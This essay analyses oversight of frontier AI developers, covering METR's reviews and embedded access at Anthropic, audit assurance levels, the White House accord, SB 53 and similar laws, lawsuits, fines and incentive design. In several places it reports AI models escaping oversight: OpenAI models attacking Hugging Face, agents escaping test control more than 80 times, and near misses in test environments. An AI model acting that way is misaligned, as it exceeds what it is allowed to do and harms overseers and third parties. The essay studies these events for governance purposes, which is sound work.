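A company could truthfully summarise either review as "METR agrees that the risk is low". That summary would leave out the more important finding, that the company's own argument did not show the risk was low. It would also hide how soon METR's conclusion could become outdated. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, reviewing it provides little reassurance about its successor.

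The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's pre-publication check. This is to Anthropic's credit, since the review was unflattering. But readers can't know how a veto affects what reviewers write, and they might not hear about a review that a company had suppressed.

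### Giving evaluators a desk inside the company

Outside evaluators usually test a model by sending it requests over the internet. This tells them little about how the company uses the model internally, or whether staff respond when something goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for letting evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as inspectors already do in banking and nuclear power.

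The early outside reviews were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

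On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a continuing arrangement with METR. The company wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also said that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Neely reports that six METR employees had joined the arrangement, with access to office space and internal tools, and sets out the terms for publishing their work:

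| | METR's reviews of May and October | Arrangement announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Anthropic's report, with some further material in May | Company tools, documents and staff |
| Can Anthropic stop publication? | Yes | No |
| What can Anthropic redact? | Sensitive information in May, any part in October | Information in categories it has defined |
| What can METR disclose about redactions? | In May, that Anthropic made them | Whether it considers them justified |

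METR published the first large result three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for just over 11 weeks, and included about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

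Readers cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, which sounds broader than the defined categories in Neely's summary. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, but it knows how much of the important evidence it cannot check.

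The access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

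The difference mattered because doubling the normal rate of progress was one way to meet Anthropic's threshold on automated research. Five days after METR's assessment, the company declared that threshold met. METR's work may have contributed, but Amodei had already warned about the speed-up in September. Under the Belfer Center study's rules, the declaration would count as a response to METR only if Anthropic had credited METR and adopted a specific mitigation.

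### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to refuse the job, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at will.

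The ties are a real weakness, but METR's published work is some evidence that they don't make it an uncritical reviewer. It has said publicly that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate, that one summary was inaccurate and that a key number was too reassuring. METR also avoids part of the problem with auditors whose clients pay them. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot make it change anything, and a company that disliked the criticism could invite a less critical reviewer next time.

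Charnock and colleagues recommend several measures that would make that harder. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, list recommendations that the company has not yet addressed, and keep control of the text. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. It would make one senior employee responsible for the response, publish a plan for each recommendation it accepts, and report on its progress. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and in the worst cases to the government. An outsider could use those documents to fill in most of the log without special access.

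### Levels of access and assurance

Reports by outside reviewers can differ enormously in how much they establish, and two proposals from January 2026 would give readers a way to tell. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify what evaluators receive:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
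|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send requests and read the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | They can also see or adjust some of its internal workings | Substantial |
| AL3 | They can examine it fully | Comprehensive |

Brundage (2026) and dozens of co-authors wrote the other proposal, "Frontier AI Auditing". Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which classify how much confidence an audit justifies, and treats deep, secure access to non-public information as a condition of a credible audit.

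At the first level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This resembles the best current practice, and the framework recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers. The second level, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access and less trust in the company's statements. The third level provides still more confidence. At the fourth level, auditors check continuously and could detect a company that was trying to deceive them, which might be enough to support a treaty between rival countries.

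The levels are useful because a claim like "independent experts audited our model" could describe any of them. At the first level, an honest auditor may still miss what a dishonest company hides. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, since a company could train its model on them. A recent pilot with Google DeepMind addressed this by preventing Google from seeing the evaluator's questions.

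*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* objects that "Frontier AI Auditing" and similar papers combine the job of producing facts, for example by trying to break into a computer system, with the job of judging what all the facts together imply about risk. The two jobs require different skills, and in practice the person judging the risk will take most facts from the company. In its October review, METR only judged Anthropic's argument, whereas AISI produced new facts in its work on GPT-5.5. A company that commissions only one kind of review has left a gap, so the log should record which kind each finding came from.

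Neither scale measures what happens afterwards. A company could give auditors complete access, earn the highest level of assurance and ignore every recommendation.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the American government. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that its four points cover controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, staff with enough power to stop models from hacking, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee to review progress. The government announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start.

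The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies then accepted, with SpaceX taking the place of xAI. The last column gives the least a company could do to comply.

| Deadline | Commitment | Least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Name a team, perhaps an existing one |
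| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract of any scope |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Adopt standards that the company wrote |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | Make an attempt to arrange the meeting |

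None of the five commitments requires companies to achieve a particular result. The commitment on standards comes closest, because a demanding standard could force a company to improve its controls, but each company can decide how demanding its standard is. The September text came nearer to requiring a result by calling for staff who could prevent models from hacking. The dated list contains nothing similar, such as a maximum number of serious incidents or a deadline for correcting a fault.

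The auditor's task is especially loosely defined. It has no deadline, and the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor could start without knowing which standards to apply. Auditors will also face pressure from the companies, because each company will choose its own auditor.

Deadlines for specific actions are still better than the usual promise to "work towards" something. Outsiders will be able to check in February whether a company has named an auditor and published a roadmap, and a company with no safety team or outside reviewer would have to change something. It also makes sense to create controls before measuring how well they work. But the December deadlines may require almost nothing new from companies that already have safety teams and outside evaluators.

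A few additions would make it possible to judge the commitments by their results. The contract could give the auditor a deadline and the right to publish a list of serious findings. The company could have 60 days to answer each one, and the auditor could then retest whatever the company claims to have fixed. The board committee could ask at its first meeting how many serious findings are still open, how old the oldest is, and who decided to leave it open.

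## Designing laws that cannot be met with paperwork alone

The White House accord relies on companies to keep their word. A law can punish those that don't, but it may produce only symbolic compliance, which scholars have studied most closely in American employment law.

### How a company's own procedures become proof of compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it or tell employers how to prevent it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying what happened next:

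1. Employers wanted to show that they obeyed an unclear law, so they created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these as protection against lawsuits, before courts had said that they offered any.
3. The procedures spread until most people expected a fair employer to have them.
4. Judges came to share this expectation and began to treat a procedure's existence as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether it worked.

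Employers in effect helped write the standard by which courts judged them. "When Organizations Rule" (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' anti-discrimination procedures. They did so most when the person suing had little power and when the case depended on things a judge could not observe directly. The study examined judges' reasoning and did not measure how much discrimination there was, and some structures do change conduct. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that employers that made particular people responsible for diversity went on to have more diverse managers, while diversity training achieved little.

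The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec extended the criticism to corporate crime in "Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance" (2003). American law often reduces the penalty for a company that has a programme to prevent misconduct. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes prevent much, and argued that courts cannot easily tell a working programme from a cosmetic one. A company can then get a lower penalty without behaving better, and the lawyers and consultants who sell the programmes have no reason to object.

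AI safety has the features that worried Edelman and Krawiec. The standard is unclear, and a judge cannot see whether a model is dangerous. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may well look at what other developers do, and it will find that they publish a safety framework and run their own evaluations.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act are the main laws on frontier AI. Illinois has since added its own. In Europe, developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice.

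| | Main duties | Who checks | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | The state receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
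| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus an independent audit | An outside auditor | Similar to the other states | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; send a report on each model to the AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand information and test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

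SB 53's core duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

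The American laws largely let the company decide what goes in its framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three state laws nearly identical apart from the Illinois audit, which campaigners had failed to get into the other two. The European Code is more detailed and expects outside evaluation in many cases, but its signatories still define their own levels of acceptable risk. The European regulator has more power over the outcome, since it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

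California came close to a stricter law. Lawfare recounts that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits, a means of shutting models down, and liability for catastrophic harm. SB 53 began as a milder replacement and became milder still. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists late changes to the bill:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
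- Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause harm.
- False statements are exempt if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.
- Developers no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The final law also dropped the attorney general's power to update key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Department of Technology can now only recommend that the legislature make changes.

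Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024) suggest in *Do policymakers mean what they say?* that lawmakers sometimes promote a procedure while silently expecting companies to adopt it only for show. That is possible here, but a simpler explanation is that the governor had vetoed the previous bill and supporters may have preferred a weak law to another veto.

### Two early tests of SB 53

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project accused it of at least three violations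 of the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project replied that this framework does not assess loss of control.

If the accusation is right, OpenAI failed to follow rules it wrote itself. The law still helped by giving outsiders a written rule to check the company against. But OpenAI could avoid the same accusation next time by deleting the tiers. Anthropic's compliance framework is already harder to violate because it is less detailed.

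The second test was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that, in the state's view, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one.

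OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but apparently not a model that took over the developer's own systems, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security rules throughout a model's development.

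### What a fine is worth to a large company

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. A company that earns $50 billion a year earns that maximum in about ten and a half minutes.

| Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation, $3 million | 32 minutes |
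| California before the late changes, $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| EU, 3% of turnover, $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The maximum penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the four missing tiers separately for each of OpenAI's three releases, there would be twelve violations, and the maximum would rise to $12 million, or just over two hours of revenue.

To deter a company, as with a dishonest auditor, a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Comparing the fine with the company's revenue only gives a sense of its scale. Suppose that skipping an assessment lets a company launch a week earlier, which is worth $20 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if payment were certain. The maximum fine of $1.5 billion would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 1.3%, but regulators seldom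 impose the maximum.

The sum leaves out the other consequences of losing such a case. A ruling that a company broke its own safety framework would help investors and customers who wanted to sue, and it might persuade some staff to leave. The resulting losses could be many times larger than the fine. But they depend on how other people react, so they will be smallest for a company whose customers cannot easily switch.

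Legislators can set the fine as a share of revenue, as the EU does, or charge it for every day the violation continues. They can also let a court keep a model off the market until the developer completes the missing assessment. That removes the gain from skipping the assessment, and nobody has to estimate how large the gain is.

### Suing companies over what they claim

A company that advertises safety it does not provide may also be breaking consumer-protection law, which long predates AI law. Florida was the first state to bring such a case against OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced the suit in June 2026, which accuses the company and Sam Altman of hiding ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal warnings.

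On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing while undermining safety for profit. They want court orders, penalties and damages, and some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had released a version for teenagers in August, so the allegations may mostly concern an older product.

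California followed in November with a complaint against OpenAI (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the company recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

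The title of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. The unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per communication. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so in principle a company could lose even if it had never promised anything.

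The federal government has a similar power over deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can cover internal records that the state safety laws do not require a company to publish, though it is not an accusation.

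The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead it obtains an order, and fines the company for breaking it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, which required regular outside assessments of its privacy protections. In 2017 its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, though the assessment covered a period in which Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order. The assessments had become the kind of paperwork that this approach is supposed to expose, and the later penalty had most of the effect.

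States can get real changes this way. Fortune reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. That case concerned harm already done to identifiable people. Deception law is harder to use against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and it cannot be used against a company that makes no claims about safety.

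### Whether punishing false claims makes companies say less

If a company can be sued for its safety claims, its lawyers may advise it to make fewer. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled this problem in "Greenwash" (2011), where a company may know of both good and bad effects it has on the environment. It cannot invent results, but it can publish the good ones and hide the rest. An activist may investigate and punish a company caught hiding results. Outsiders do not know whether a silent company is hiding bad news or has no news.

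Lyon and Maxwell found that more pressure reduces greenwashing but makes some companies disclose less. To see why, suppose a company has one good and one bad safety result. Each invented figure below is what the company gains from outsiders' opinion of it, minus any expected penalty.

| What the company publishes | Well-regarded company | Poorly regarded company |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good result, no penalty | 130 | 130 |
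| Only the good result, expected penalty of 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Both results | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing | 115 | 80 |

Without a penalty, both companies publish only the good result. With the penalty, the poorly regarded company publishes both, because people would assume the worst if it kept quiet. The well-regarded company publishes neither, because people give it the benefit of the doubt. The objection is therefore right about some companies, possibly those with the best safety reputations.

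In the model, the well-regarded company would publish both results if staying silent reduced its value by 20, from 115 to 95. A legal duty to disclose can impose that loss. Lyon and Maxwell found that environmental management systems have a related effect on companies with poor prospects. Once outsiders know that a company measures its own performance, it can no longer plausibly claim to have nothing to report.

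SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework but lets them keep it vague. A law that listed the results companies must publish, including failed and abandoned tests, would work better alongside penalties for deception. Legislators could also reduce penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack although SB 53 did not require it to, and the lawsuit that followed may make other companies more reluctant to volunteer such information.

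### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a policy analyst cited by Gallagher, argues against detailed rules. He considers SB 53's lack of prescription arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and thinks technologists should lead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to a note in Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), but his argument does not depend on his employer. If a legislature had copied xAI's 50% limit on lying into law in 2025, every developer would now have to meet a limit that is a poor measure of the danger.

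Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. They describe the law as a way to gather evidence, under which companies design their own safeguards and the state verifies their claims. This approach makes sense only if the state can verify them, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and get enough information about serious incidents.

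Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write technical standards, but objects that the companies should not write them either. Her model is accounting. A non-profit board of experts writes the rules for American companies' accounts, and the SEC oversees it. Two proposals would create something similar for AI:

- In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led body to test advanced models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the securities industry regulates its own brokers under government supervision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the idea by September.
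- Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators in 2023. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm. Private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them, and each developer would have to buy the services of one.

A single body run by the industry may set standards that all its members already meet. If regulators compete, a developer can choose the most lenient one, just as a polluter in Gujarat could choose its auditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve the required results. But nobody can yet measure how much a developer has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, so the government might end up checking procedures instead. The scheme suits harms that happen often enough for the government to count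 them, such as successful frauds committed with a company's model.

The FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives proposal backed by OpenAI, would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies also had to correct the faults that testers find.

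### What insurance, whistleblowers and joint commitments would reward

Three further proposals try to change incentives without relying on a regulator to set technical standards.

| Proposal | What it rewards | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Lower expected losses, if the insurer can judge them | The insurer prices a checklist |
| Whistleblower protection | Little; it removes a punishment for speaking up | The people who know are not covered |
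| Joint commitments among rivals | Taking precautions when competitors do too | Companies agree on something they already do |

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so even perfect liability law would give it too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and its developer has assets of $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion. An insurer that had to cover more of the damage would charge the developer for the risk and could demand precautions.

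Insurance also protects the company from the cost of its own mistakes, which may make it less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, and some that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. The paper therefore argues against a broad requirement to buy cover and for a narrow one limited to catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer that developers might own jointly. It would also forbid a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary. The author works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. The hardest part is still pricing an unprecedented catastrophe, and an insurer that cannot do so may instead just ask whether the client has a safety framework.

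Whistleblowers can report what published documents leave out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing critical safety incidents", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and lets them report to the attorney general or federal authorities. They can sue if the company retaliates, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But an engineer who finds a hidden test result may not qualify because of their job, and contractors do not qualify at all. Winshell (2025) reports on criticism of these limits in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

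Protection also does not compensate whistleblowers for a lost career. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Small fines also weaken this remedy. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so even a 30% award would be only $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

**Joint commitments.** Competition can stop a company from taking a precaution that it would accept if its rivals took it too. Suppose two companies each gain 2 if both pause development, and nothing if neither does. A company that pauses alone loses 9, while its rival gains 6. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. A contract with a penalty of more than 4 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice for each company, as long as the other paused too.

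Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also lists milder forms of cooperation than an agreement to pause, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and sharing computing power for safety work. American competition law may discourage all of these, because an agreement to pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, and exchanging technical information can help companies collude. Felstead proposes clearer official guidance and new legislation modelled on existing exceptions for joint research.

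The legal worry is reasonable, since customers would be harmed if companies used safety as an excuse to limit competition. Responsible Care also showed that an industry can agree on many activities without agreeing on any result. An exception could therefore cover only agreements that state a danger, a measurable trigger and an end date, and require the companies to give the government a copy.

### Whether safety practices are a way to avoid regulation

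*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies' safety practices also help them influence the law. It borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software, between technologies that help a company avoid an existing law, for instance by making violations harder to detect, and technologies that help it shape future laws. Wu had associated shaping laws mainly with lobbying.

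Yew and Judge put safety evaluations in the second group. They argue that evaluations make the companies look like the natural technical authority and encourage lawmakers to build on voluntary promises. Companies can then, they say, argue for delaying strict rules because the science is young. They quote Amodei's response to SB 1047, in which he called the "nascency" of evaluations a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023.

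They do not claim that the practices are useless or that companies adopt them in bad faith, and their evidence could not show either. The science of evaluation was young in 2024. But the state laws turned out much as their argument predicts, because they are built around companies' own frameworks. OpenAI now supports this approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState, and Anthropic backed SB 53. A company might support these laws because it sincerely wants regulation and sees them as a first step, or because it hopes they will take the place of stricter rules.

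Future lobbying should help distinguish these motives. A company that treats SB 53 as a first step should support compulsory audits, minimum contents for frameworks and larger fines as evaluations improve. OpenAI's request to cover models in training is some evidence of this, although it came after an embarrassing attack and used a narrow definition. Supporting a federal law that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would count against a company. Gallagher reports that the White House recommended roughly such a law in March 2026, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may still challenge some state laws.

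### Testing a draft law

Someone drafting or judging an AI safety law can imagine a company with excellent lawyers and nobody working on safety, then ask which duties it could meet. It could meet most of the duties in the American laws:

| Duty | How the company could comply | A change that would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Write vague promises | List required contents, including every test result |
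| Follow the framework | Promise almost nothing | Have a separate body set minimum safeguards |
| Report serious incidents | Avoid looking for them | Require monitoring, including of models in training |
| Have an audit | Ask the auditor to compare its conduct with its own vague framework | Assign the auditor and let them test the models |
| Protect whistleblowers | Give few people a job that qualifies | Cover all staff and contractors |

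Each change has a drawback. Small developers may struggle to pay for monitoring, a list of required tests will become outdated, and some published results could help criminals. A law can limit these problems by applying only to the largest companies, letting a technical body revise the list every year, and requiring companies to send sensitive results to the regulator instead of publishing them.

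The best available substitute for a measured result is probably the number of near misses, such as a model escaping from a test environment without hurting anyone. OpenAI has reported more than 80, which suggests that near misses are common enough to count. But if the law fined companies for each one, companies would gain by detecting fewer. A better law would impose little or no fine for near misses that a company promptly reports and fixes, and a very large fine for those it hides. Inspectors would also need access to a random sample of each company's monitoring records to tell whether it had few near misses or had stopped looking for them.
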